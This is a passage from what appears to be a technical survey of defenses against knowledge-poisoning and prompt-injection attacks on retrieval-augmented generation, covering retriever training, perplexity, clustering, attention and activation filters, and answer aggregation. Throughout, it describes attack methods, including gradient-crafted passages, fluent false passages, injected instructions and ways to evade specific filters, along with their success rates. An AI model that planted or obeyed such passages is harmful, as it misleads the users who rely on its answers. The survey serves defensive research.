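| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
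| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Of these retrievers, only Contriever uses the dot product, so the results for BGE-M3 and Linq show that cosine similarity alone is not enough protection. Within a family, larger retrievers seem harder to fool. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 retriever (0.6 billion parameters) to 11.0% for the largest. Size doesn't explain the differences between families, since Linq and GTE are the same size.

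GTE's developers have not published the details of its training, so nobody else can say why it did so well. GTE lets each token draw on the words after it as well as those before. The researchers gave the small Qwen3 model the same ability, but this did not consistently improve its robustness. A zero success rate for one search method doesn't prove that no effective passage exists, and a different optimizer might find one.

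In every pairing of the eight retrievers, passages written for one reached the top 20 on the other for less than 1% of queries. A more determined attacker would train a copy of the hidden retriever and then optimize passages against the copy. The 2026 study did not test this attack because training good copies of such large models is expensive.

### Training on poisoned examples

Adversarial training adds attack passages to the retriever's training data as hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but that the retriever should rank low. HotFlip was too slow to produce many attack passages. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart et al., 2025) presents a faster method, which alters the vectors of a passage's tokens and uses a second network to turn the result back into text. Each passage takes about two minutes. The text is still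 nonsense, but its words follow one another more naturally than HotFlip's.

In a preliminary test, they generated 7,000 such passages and used them to train SimLM, a dense retriever, a little further. This reduced the attack's success rate by a relative 7.9% on average across six datasets, so a rate of 90% would fall to about 83%. Ranking quality on ordinary queries did not decline. Longer training might achieve more, but this reduction is too small to rely on as a defense.

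Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained a retriever on passages closer to the lies that a RAG operator worries about. A language model rewrote correct passages to add fabricated statements, reverse key facts or introduce bad reasoning. The training then penalized the retriever whenever the correct passage d⁺ failed to beat the rewritten one d⁻ by at least 0.2:

loss = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

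If the false version scores 0.80 and the true one 0.85, the loss is 0.15, and training moves the scores further apart. With 10% poison in the Natural Questions data, attacks still succeeded on 7.2% of queries after this training. The data came from only 1,000 samples, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may partly memorize which passages are right for the training questions. Learning to prefer Everest to Fuji would not obviously help it reject a false claim about a river that was not in its training data.

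### Keyword search and reranking

Hybrid retrieval combines a dense retriever with keyword search, usually BM25, which scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. BM25 has no gradients to follow, and a HotFlip passage has no particular reason to contain the right words. A common way to merge the two rankings gives each passage a score of

1 / (60 + dense rank) + 1 / (60 + keyword rank)

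A gibberish passage that ranks first in the dense list and does not appear in the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.016. A legitimate passage that ranks fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, so it ranks higher.

When Kumar and colleagues tested BM25 alone, their poisoning attack never succeeded at poisoning ratios of 5% to 20%, and succeeded 1.1% of the time at 30%. This is a little surprising, since the rewritten passages kept the original keywords and should have matched about as well as the originals. The result doesn't show that keyword search would resist an attacker who targets it. Copying the question into the passage, as the basic PoisonedRAG attack does, should raise the passage's rank in both keyword and embedding search.

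Keyword search also finds fewer relevant passages on most collections. In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, BM25 scored 29.5 out of 100 for ranking quality on Natural Questions, while Qwen3 scored 64.9. BM25 scored higher than Qwen3 on a collection of debate arguments. Giving keyword search more weight for security could therefore make ordinary answers worse.

Reranking adds a second model that scores the query and a passage together. This is too slow for a whole collection, so the system reranks only the candidates that the first retriever returns. An attacker then has to get past both models, but the two may share weaknesses. Li and Lupart took nonsense passages optimized against SimLM's retriever and tested them on other systems. They counted an attack as successful if the nonsense outranked at least one relevant passage, even if it didn't reach the top of the list. The attacks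 nearly always succeeded more often on SimLM's own reranker than on DPR, a separate dense retriever. RankLLaMA, a reranker built on a large language model, was fairly resistant. A reranker from a different family than the retriever therefore seems safer.

### Splitting passages and masking tokens

If a passage ranks highly because of a small amount of planted text, a defender can try to dilute or remove that text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for each, and neither requires retraining the retriever.

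RAGPart cuts each document into, say, five fragments and embeds each one separately. It averages the vectors of every set of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document. The system runs one search for each of the ten combinations and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. Averaging weakens the effect of a planted fragment. If that fragment has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and the other two have 0.2, the average is only 0.43. A clean document should lose less similarity, because retrievers tend to give different parts of the same document similar vectors.

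RAGPart's theory assumes that one planted fragment in a set of three is too weak to win and that two are enough. With two planted fragments out of five, only three of the ten sets contain both, so the other seven form a majority. If the defender joined the text of the fragments before embedding, nine of the ten sets would contain some planted text at full strength. With three planted fragments, seven of the ten sets contain at least two, and the guarantee fails. RAGPart also multiplies the number of stored vectors by ten.

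RAGMask works at query time. It retrieves more documents than the system needs, hides a few tokens of each at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a group of tokens lowers the similarity by a threshold δ or more, RAGMask deletes them. It then ranks the documents again. With 20 documents of 200 tokens each and ten tokens hidden at a time, this takes 400 extra runs of the embedding model per query.

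Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods by adding text to irrelevant documents so that the retriever would return them. Their strongest attack used a language model to rewrite the document fluently around the query. The table shows results on Natural Questions, first how often the retriever found at least one relevant document when there was no attack, then how often it returned at least one poisoned document.

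| Retriever | Relevant found: no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask | Poison returned: no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defenses stopped most of the poisoned documents, but the paper's claim that they preserve normal performance is hard to accept. With E5, the best of the four retrievers, RAGPart raised the share of queries that returned no relevant document from 6% to 24%. RAGMask did less harm, although its two sets of results list different mask lengths and may not come from the same configuration. Legitimate documents also rank highly because of particular words, so deleting "highest mountain" from a page about Everest lowers its score, just as deleting planted text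 lowers the score of a poisoned page.

A separate test on FiQA, a set of financial questions, shows how much the results depend on the threshold. All the RAGMask results here use a mask of ten tokens.

| Setting | Relevant found, no attack | Poison returned |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74% | 95% |
| δ = 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| δ = 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| δ = 0.01 | 66% | 7% |

Masking may not account for all of the improvement that makes the middle setting look attractive. Hiding ten tokens would rarely cause a drop of 0.5, yet with δ at 0.5 the paper still reports a poison rate of 57% instead of 95%.

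San Kim and colleagues proposed gradient-based masked token probability (GMTP) in 2025. It uses gradients, as attackers do, to find the tokens that most raise a passage's similarity to the query. It then hides those tokens, and a language model trained to fill in blanks estimates how likely each one was in its context. Tokens chosen by an optimizer usually fit their context badly, so GMTP removes passages whose most influential tokens are very improbable. Unlike RAGMask, it doesn't treat a word as suspicious merely because it matters to the similarity score. A false sentence in normal wording would probably pass this check.

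### Certifying a ranking

Random masking can also give a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, apply it to a reranker, which scores many copies of a passage with different words hidden and takes the average. Suppose an attacker changes R words in a passage of T words, and each copy leaves u words visible. When a mask hides every changed word, the copy is identical to one from the original passage, so the attack has no effect on its score. The share of masks that leave at least one changed word visible is

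Δ = 1 − C(T − R, u) / C(T, u)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the changes can raise the average by at most Δ. If the tenth passage's average exceeds the eleventh's by more than Δ, no such edit to the eleventh can move it into the top ten.

For a 50-word passage with five changed words, Δ is 0.93 if the reranker hides 60% of the words, and almost no lead is large enough. Hiding 90% lowers Δ to 0.42, but the reranker must then judge relevance from five words. Liu and colleagues tighten the limit by estimating the average score of the affected copies instead of assuming it is 1. They report certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text.

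That figure needs checking, because the printed proof appears to double-count the probability of drawing a mask. The extra factor would reduce the limit to almost nothing and certify nearly every ranking. The reported rates are far below 100%, so the experiments may not have used the printed formula.

The measured results don't depend on the proof. Placing the query at the start of a passage got the passage into the top ten in 92.9% of attempts against an ordinary BERT reranker. With 60% of words hidden, the rate was 33.3%, and with 90% hidden it was 11.9%. With 60% hidden, a standard measure of ranking quality on MS-MARCO fell only from 34.3 to 34.1.

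The guarantee covers edits to a passage that the system has already ranked below the cutoff. It would suit a wiki where an attacker can change a few words of an existing page. It doesn't cover a new page, because the attacker wrote all of it and there is no original to compare it with.

### False passages that deserve their rank

All these defenses look for a passage that ranks higher than its content warrants. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of the query "Where is Mount Everest located?" and two passages, one placing the mountain between Nepal and Tibet and the other in Spain. Both are about Everest's location, so both deserve a high rank by the retriever's standard. They argue that a defense has to deal with a relevant but false passage like the second when the model generates the answer.

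Even a retriever that ignored all the text attackers add to get their documents retrieved would let many attacks through. In the early PoisonedRAG tests, the false claims usually succeeded without that text.

A hardened retriever does limit how many questions one passage can affect. A successful HotFlip passage can be retrieved for thousands of unrelated queries, and a seller could use similar tricks to make a product appear in irrelevant searches. A plausible lie about Everest is retrieved mainly for questions about Everest, so an attacker who wants to corrupt answers on many subjects has to write and place a passage for each.

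## Filtering passages before the model reads them

A relevant but false passage, like the Mount Fuji one, can still be filtered out after retrieval, before the model reads it. A filter scores each retrieved passage, removes those on the wrong side of a threshold and passes the rest to the model. A stricter threshold lets through fewer poisoned passages but removes more harmless ones, and removing the only passage that answers the question can do as much damage as an attack. Most filters measure how a passage is written or how it affects the model, not whether it is true, so each one works only against attacks that affect what it measures.

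### Unusual wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, calculate it for a passage R of n words as

f(R) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word i | the words before it)

where p is the probability that a small model, GPT-2, gives to each word. (Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of this average, but both put passages in the same order.) HotFlip's gibberish scores high. A fluent lie written by a language model does not, and when Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, plotted the scores of clean and poisoned passages, the two ranges overlapped heavily. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a threshold on whole-passage perplexity missed 41% of PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions and removed 70% of the harmless ones.

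Their own filter, RAGuard, scores the two halves of each passage separately. One of the two parts of a PoisonedRAG passage may read much worse than the other, and an average over the whole passage would hide the difference. RAGuard removes a passage if it fails any of these tests:

- The difference in perplexity between the halves is unusually large in either direction.
- The half with the higher perplexity scores unusually high.
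- The passage is unusually similar to the query.

The thresholds come from 1,000 passages drawn at random from the collection. A score counts as unusual if it falls in the top 2.5% of that sample. For the difference between halves, the bottom 2.5% also counts. Because a passage is removed if it fails any one test, up to 10% of harmless passages could be lost even when the filter works as intended. To make up for this, RAGuard retrieves 15 passages instead of five and gives the model the best five that remain.

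Applied as written, the similarity test would remove almost every retrieved passage. The 15 retrieved passages are the most similar to the query in a collection of millions, so nearly all of them would rank above 97.5% of a random sample. The reported false-positive rates are low, so the experiments must have compared the passages with something other than a random sample. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter, they avoided this problem by setting the thresholds from clean passages retrieved for other queries.

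Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG with k = 5, five poisoned passages per question and GPT-3.5. RAGuard missed 3.8% of poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS-MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA, and it removed 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9% of harmless ones, respectively. They report that GPT-3.5 then answered 97% to 99.9% of the questions correctly, which is surprisingly high. Zhou and colleagues measured 76% for GPT-4o on Natural Questions with no attack, so the questions or the scoring must have differed.

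RAGuard depends on combining its tests. On MS-MARCO, the perplexity tests alone missed 35% of the poisoned passages, and the similarity test alone missed 80%. The full filter still caught about 95% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions after GPT-4 rewrote them to read naturally. However, in an independent retest by Kumar and Sahaym, deleting the copied question from each passage sharply raised the filter's miss rate.

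Cheng and colleagues also derive a minimum accuracy for the filtered system, but their formula doesn't cover targeted attacks. It uses the fraction of passages in the whole collection that are poisoned as the probability that a retrieved passage is poisoned. Five poisoned passages among millions are a tiny fraction, but they can be all five of the passages retrieved for the question they target.

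Two other works are called RAGuard. One is a benchmark of misleading retrieval results, and the other is the 2026 defense by Kumar and colleagues, which combines a retriever trained on false passages with a filter that works quite differently from Cheng's.

### Passages that resemble one another

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually generates them from the same prompt, so they are near-copies. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured an average cosine similarity on MS-MARCO of 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between harmless ones. Their filter, RAGDefender, uses this difference to estimate how many passages are poisoned and then to choose which to remove.

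To make the estimate, RAGDefender sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. It also picks the five words with the highest TF-IDF weights, a measure that favors words used often in some passages and rarely in the rest. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of these words, the filter takes the larger cluster to be poisoned, and otherwise the smaller one. The size of that cluster is the estimate, N. The filter then lists the most similar pairs of passages, N(N − 1)/2 of them but always at least one. Each passage gets a score from the pairs it belongs to:

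score(i) = Σ sim(i, j)², summed over the listed pairs that include passage i

(A pair with a negative similarity would count against the passage.) The filter removes the N passages with the highest scores.

Suppose the attacker has placed five Fuji passages in the top ten for the mountain query, alongside three about Everest, one about Mauna Kea and one about mountaineering. Each pair of Fuji passages has a similarity of 0.95, and no other pair exceeds 0.7. Clustering separates the five Fuji passages from the five others, so N = 5 whichever cluster is treated as poisoned. The Fuji passages form ten pairs, which are the ten most similar pairs in the list. Each Fuji passage belongs to four of these pairs and scores 4 × 0.95² = 3.61, while the other passages score zero. RAGDefender therefore removes all five Fuji passages, and the model reads only the five legitimate passages.

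The same procedure goes wrong with one Fuji passage and six about Everest. Suppose clustering puts the Fuji passage in its own group. If the filter treats the smaller group as suspect, N = 1 and it lists only the most similar pair, which is almost certainly two Everest passages, so it removes one of them and keeps Fuji. But if the important words come from the Everest passages, six of the ten passages contain them, so the filter treats the larger group as suspect and N = 9. It then removes the nine passages that most resemble the others, and Fuji is probably the one left.

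Neither cluster can be empty, so by these formulas RAGDefender removes at least one passage from every result, even when there is no attack. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found little harm to ordinary answers, with accuracy on Natural Questions falling by 2% for Gemini and not measurably for the other models. This may be because each question in their test sets had one passage with the answer and four on related subjects, so legitimate passages were unlikely to resemble each other. But on a well-covered topic like Everest, many legitimate passages say the same thing in similar words, as do reprinted news stories and successive versions of a company policy.

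RAGDefender's headline result comes from a test with 20 poisoned passages to five harmless ones. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 89% of Natural Questions queries with Gemini 1.5 Pro before filtering and on 2% after. Kim and colleagues give k, the number of retrieved passages, as 5, but the filter estimated 21.4 poisoned passages on average, so it must have examined about 25. When the attacker made the poisoned passages less alike, with two for each harmless one on MS-MARCO, the filter still reduced the success rate from 97% to 15%. With a single poisoned passage, on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time after filtering. For HotpotQA, the filter estimates the number of poisoned passages differently, by counting those whose mean and median similarity to the rest are both above the overall level.

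The first stage of TrustRAG also looks for a tight cluster but has a safeguard for the single-passage case. It splits the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and checks the word overlap within a group using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. TrustRAG leaves a group alone if it mixes poisoned and clean passages, because these overlap less than copies of the same false claim do. Its cutoffs are fixed, and Kumar and Sahaym list them as 0.88 and 0.25, presumably for cosine similarity and ROUGE-L. Zhou and colleagues tested this stage by itself against PoisonedRAG, using Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, apparently with k = 5.

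| Poisoned passages among the five | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, first stage only | Correct answers, first stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 62% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 51% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 67% |

The attack's success rate falls from 50% to 2% when a second poisoned passage is added. In the last row, the model answered 67% of questions correctly even though every retrieved passage was poisoned. Llama scored 70% on these questions without retrieval, so the model was presumably answering from memory once the filter had removed the poisoned passages. It could not have done that for questions about a private document or a recent event.

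Zhou and colleagues intend the first stage, clustering, to let single poisoned passages through to a second stage, which compares them with the model's own knowledge. They also tested PoisonedRAG passages with deliberately varied style and reasoning. The attack succeeded at most 9% of the time, but both stages were running, so the result doesn't show whether clustering alone can handle varied passages.

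### Attention and activations

A language model writes each word by assigning attention weights to the earlier text, which determine how much each part contributes to that word. If one planted passage causes a false answer, the model may concentrate its attention on that passage. AV-Filter, from *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), uses this pattern. As Zhang and colleagues describe it in *InceptionRAG*, the filter gives each passage an attention score and calculates the variance of the scores. As long as the variance is above a threshold τ, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage and recalculates.

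Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Fuji passage gets 55% of the attention and the other nine get 5% each. The variance is 0.0225. If τ is 0.01, the filter removes the Fuji passage, then stops because the remaining nine have equal scores. Suppose instead that five Fuji passages get 15% each and five clean ones get 5% each. The poisoned passages have 75% of the attention, but the variance is only 0.0025, so the filter removes nothing. In principle, an attention filter is best suited to catching the lone poisoned passage that clustering misses, but it can miss multiple copies.

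With one passage in ten corrupted and no defense, attacks in *Through the Stealth Lens* succeeded up to 88.2% of the time. AV-Filter reduced this to an average of 6.6% on RQA-MC, a set of multiple-choice questions about the news. A clean passage can draw as much attention as a corrupted one if it is the only passage with the answer. Kumar and Sahaym note that the filter's published false-positive rates range from 5% to 45%.

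An adaptive attacker would write a passage that produces the false answer without standing out. *Through the Stealth Lens* expresses this as minimizing

L₁ + λ × L₂

where L₁ is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's answer, L₂ is the variance of attention across passages, and λ sets how much the second goal matters. Existing attacks do well on the first term and badly on the second. Calculating either one takes access to a model's internals. The defender needs that access too, which many commercial models don't provide.

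Other filters use activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi et al., 2026) proposes CEG-RAG, which takes activations from the reranker instead of the model that writes the answer. An operator can therefore use it with a closed commercial model, and a system that already reranks its passages computes these activations anyway. CEG-RAG learns from sets of passages by multi-instance learning, a technique for working out which members of a set account for the set's label. It decides whether a set contains poison, identifies the suspicious passages and replaces them with others, so the model still gets the usual number of passages.

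In tests on MS-MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of the poisoned passages. Moradi and colleagues describe its false-positive rate as very low. It reduced attack success by an average of 88.74%. If that is a relative reduction, a success rate of 90% would fall to about 10%. The figures are for a single poisoning attack, and a trained detector may do worse on attacks unlike its training examples.

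*RevPRAG* (2024) detects false answers caused by poisoned passages by examining the answering model's activations as it responds. The defender writes enough poisoned passages to produce many false answers, then trains a detector on the activations from both true and false answers. This can catch a false answer however the passages are worded, provided that being misled leaves a consistent pattern in the model's activations. But RevPRAG classifies the finished answer, so it can flag an attack without identifying which passage to remove. The detector is also tied to one model, because activations have different meanings in different models.

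### Answering again with one passage left out

The filter in the 2026 RAGuard needs neither internal access nor training examples. It tests each passage's influence directly, by removing it and asking the question again. With five passages, the model answers once from all five and once for each set of four, which makes six calls before the final answer. Each passage gets the score

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, H − H′)

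where s is the similarity between the original answer and the answer without that passage. H is the model's uncertainty with all the passages present, estimated from the probabilities of the words it chose, and H′ is its uncertainty without this one. In the main experiments Kumar and colleagues set no cutoff on the score but removed the single passage with the highest one.

For example, a model might answer "Fuji" from one passage about Fuji, three about Everest and one about Mauna Kea. Without the Fuji passage, it answers "Everest". If the two answers have a similarity of 0.6 and uncertainty falls by 0.4, the Fuji passage scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Removing one of the Everest passages instead leaves the answer at "Fuji", and that passage scores about zero, so the filter correctly removes the Fuji passage.

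If there are two Fuji passages, however, removing either one leaves the other to support the same answer, so both get low scores. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their code can repeat the test after each removal, but they have not measured how well that works.

They also argue that the score separates poisoned passages from merely important ones, because only removing poison makes the model more certain. At best, this reasoning applies to the score's second term. The first term rises whenever removing a passage changes the answer, so a passage that holds the only correct answer can also score highly. They list such unusual but harmless passages among the filter's known failures and have not yet tested the two terms separately.

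The filter reduced the attack success rate on Natural Questions to zero in every configuration tested, all with GPT-4o-mini, k = 5 and at most one poisoned passage. But the attack was weak even without the filter, succeeding on 10.1% of queries at 10% poison with an ordinary dense retriever. No condition had more than 190 queries open to attack, so the filter had to stop at most about 19 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues say the filter should be tested against PoisonedRAG next.

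### Combining filters

Since the signals fail on different attacks, several systems combine them. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, put three filters in a row:

1. The first embeds the retrieved passages again with a model unrelated to the retriever, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. With 50 passages retrieved and five poisoned, the poison should be in the minority.
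2. The second compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if the overlap exceeds 0.8. One of its measures is shared pairs of words, and a Fuji passage that opens with "what is the highest mountain" contains every pair in the question. A help page that uses the same question as its heading would fail too.
3. The third asks a language model whether each passage contradicts what the model already believes. By default it runs only when the first two disagree.

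Bin Munir and colleagues tested the default version with GPT-3.5-turbo, k = 50 and five PoisonedRAG passages per question, each beginning with the question.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defense | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers under attack, no defense | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
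| Correct answers, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |

Most of this protection comes from detecting the copied question. On Natural Questions, the second filter alone reduced attack success to 4%, while the clustering filter alone left it at 33%. HotFlip's gradient-optimized passages don't repeat the question, and they succeeded about 74% of the time without a defense, 53% with the first two filters and 27.8% with all three.

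An attacker doesn't need gradients to get past the second filter. When Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased the opening question, an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50. This attack succeeded on Natural Questions 45% of the time without a defense and 32% of the time with the first two filters. Running the third filter on every passage reduced the success rate to 15%.

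On Natural Questions, the clustering filter removed about 17 of the 50 passages for each query, although only five were poisoned. With k = 5, it had too few passages to sort reliably, and attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues report that using a separate embedding model made no measurable difference. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time with it and 33% with the retriever's own embeddings.

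Cheng's RAGuard removes a passage that fails any test, and TRIS removes one that fails any layer it reaches, so each added filter also removes some harmless passages. In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to keep more of them by removing a passage only if two filters both flag it. If each filter caught 80% of poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, and their errors were independent, requiring both flags would remove 64% of the poisoned passages and 1% of the harmless ones, while requiring only one would remove 96% and 19%.

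SeCon-RAG uses two filters. One flags passages that lie very close to the center of a cluster, according to the paper's text, although the printed formulas would remove those far from the center. The other uses a language model to list the people, places and things in a passage, its apparent purpose and the relations it states. The system turns this information into a graph, with a node for each entity and a link for each relation. A language model then compares the graph with graphs of a few human-verified documents and scores it from 0 to 1, and the filter flags passages with low scores.

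Si and colleagues expect honest passages to produce well-connected graphs and poisoned ones to produce sparse graphs with isolated claims. An honest passage about Everest that resembles its neighbors could then be kept even if the clustering filter flags it, because its graph is well connected. But a careful attacker could give a false passage a well-connected graph too, by linking Mount Fuji to Japan, its height and the surveyors who measured it.

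The rule also does little about a single planted passage. With no copies nearby, the clustering filter should usually miss it, so it stays in the collection even if the other filter flags it. Si and colleagues leave such cases to a later stage, where the model checks the remaining passages against the question, each other and its own knowledge.

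## Answering from separate passages and combining the answers

Some poisoned passages will get past any filter. In ordinary RAG, the model reads them in the same prompt as the other passages, so any passage can affect every word of the answer. If a user asks which mountain is the highest, for example, a poisoned passage can discredit the passages that support Everest as well as offer Mount Fuji as the answer.

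The damage a poisoned passage does depends partly on where it appears. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) put one passage with an injected instruction among ten Google results for each of 100 news questions from RealtimeQA. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 64% to 49% when the poisoned passage came first and to 12% when it came last. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 77% to 49% when the passage came first and to 64% when it came last.

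A system can avoid this by asking the model the question once per passage, in separate calls, so that text in one call can't affect the answer in another. It then combines the answers using a rule that limits each one's influence. Xiang and colleagues call this strategy isolate-then-aggregate, and their defense, RobustRAG, applies it to RAG. For the mountain query, ten separate calls might produce six answers of Everest, one of Mauna Kea, one of Fuji, and two of "I don't know" from the passages about mountaineering. A poisoned passage written as a correction no longer appears alongside the passages it claims to correct, and it accounts for one answer in ten.

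For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest", "Everest is the highest" and "Sagarmatha" (the mountain's Nepali name) are the same answer in different words. Asking a language model to merge the ten answers would bring back the original problem, since the attacker's answer could contain an instruction to the merging model. RobustRAG offers two alternatives, one that counts keywords and one that adds up probabilities.

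### Counting keywords

Keyword aggregation has four steps:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information. The system discards those replies and counts the remaining answers, n.
2. A language-processing program extracts keywords from each answer. These are mainly nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs, plus phrases made of several such words in a row. A keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
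3. The system keeps every keyword whose count is at least μ = min(α × n, β).
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, listed alphabetically. It sees neither the passages nor the counts.

For short answers, the default settings are α = 0.2 and β = 3. In the mountain example n is 8, so μ is min(1.6, 3) = 1.6. "Everest" has a count of six, and "mount" has seven because the Fuji answer also contains it. "Fuji" and "Mauna Kea" have one each, so the system drops them. The final call includes only the keywords "Everest", "mount" and "Mount Everest", which give the model little reason to answer anything else.

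This rule is more lenient than a majority vote. With ten passages, α × n can't exceed 2, so β never applies and any keyword found in two answers is kept. An attacker with two passages could therefore get "Fuji" onto the list. An attacker with one could name Mauna Kea instead, raising its count from one to two. The model would then have to choose between two mountains from a list that doesn't show that six answers supported Everest.

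If five or fewer passages produce an answer, the threshold is 1 or less, so a single "Fuji" passes the filter. This could happen often, because many search results don't help. Shen and colleagues found that on average only 26% of the results for RealtimeQA questions and 31% of those for Natural Questions contained the true answer word for word. When the filter removes nothing, the defense relies on the model to choose the right keyword. That is still safer than a joined prompt, because the attacker's arguments and instructions are gone and only a few words remain.

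Shen and colleagues also tested keyword aggregation with several poisoned passages. They replaced unhelpful results with paraphrases of helpful ones, so that every passage contained the answer, and then poisoned the last four of ten. The six remaining passages would have won a majority vote, but accuracy on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B was only about 26%. The lenient threshold probably explains much of the low accuracy. Setting α to 0.5 and β to 5 would exclude any keyword with four votes out of ten, whether true or false.

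Reducing an answer to keywords also discards the relations between them. For example, "Fuji, not Everest" adds one to the count for each mountain. This matters little when the answer is a name or a date, but it can ruin a paragraph-length answer. Mohanty and colleagues describe Cordon-MAS, a system that keeps more of the content. One agent turns the documents into structured claims, another checks the claims against each other, and the agent that writes the answer receives only the verified claims.

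### Adding up probabilities

RobustRAG's other method, decoding aggregation, combines the passages while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time, first giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Decoding aggregation runs the model once for each passage, always with the same partial answer, and adds the probabilities:

total(t) = Σ p(t | question, passage j, answer so far), summed over the passages j

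The method first drops any passage for which the model is at least 99% likely to reply "I don't know". At each step it then compares the two tokens with the highest totals. If the gap is greater than a threshold η, it writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would predict from the question and the partial answer alone.

Suppose the answer to the mountain query so far is "Mount". With made-up probabilities, the next step might look like this:

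| Passages | "Everest" | "Fuji" |
|---|---|---|
| Six about Everest | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 0 |
| One about Mauna Kea | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One poisoned | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.7 | 1.1 |

The gap is 4.6, so the system writes "Everest". No probability can exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can narrow the gap by at most 1, however persuasive it is. Unlike the keyword list, the totals also reflect how many passages support each answer.

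For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, so the system always picks the leading token unless there is a tie. For biographies they tried 1 and 4. With only three Everest passages, the gap in the example would shrink to 1.9, so a system with η at 4 would fall back on the model's own prediction. The fallback works well for words that follow from the grammar of the sentence, and poisoned passages can't affect it directly, but it is a guess when a fact appears only in a private document.

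Decoding aggregation needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's interface would have required a new call for every token and every passage. Keyword aggregation needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model.

### How many passages to read together

Both methods can work with small groups of passages. RobustRAG puts ω neighboring passages from the ranked list in each group, which gives k/ω groups, rounded up. Larger groups tend to produce better answers because the model has more information in each call. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, groups of three removed the seven-point accuracy loss that decoding aggregation caused when there was no attack.

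Larger groups also mean fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, the last with only one passage. A poisoned passage can control its group's answer, as it could in a joined prompt, and the system then loses the information from up to two legitimate passages in that group. Two poisoned passages in different groups can control half the votes. If a single group contains all ten passages, the system is ordinary RAG.

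The keyword threshold parameter α should increase with the group size. With groups of two there are at most five answers, so at α = 0.2 the threshold never exceeds 1 and filters out no keywords.

### Results against attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 queries from each question set. Each query had ten Google results, one of them poisoned, and the group size was one. The poisoned passage contained either an instruction to give the attacker's answer or a false text written in the style of PoisonedRAG. They repeated the malicious text ten times within the passage to make the attack stronger. The table shows attack success rates.

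| Model and question set | Attack | Joined prompt | Keyword | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Instruction | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | False statement | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Instruction | 85% | 11% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | False statement | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | Instruction | 97% | 12% | 5% |
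| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | False statement | 76% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Instruction | 93% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | False statement | 38% | 9% | 5% |

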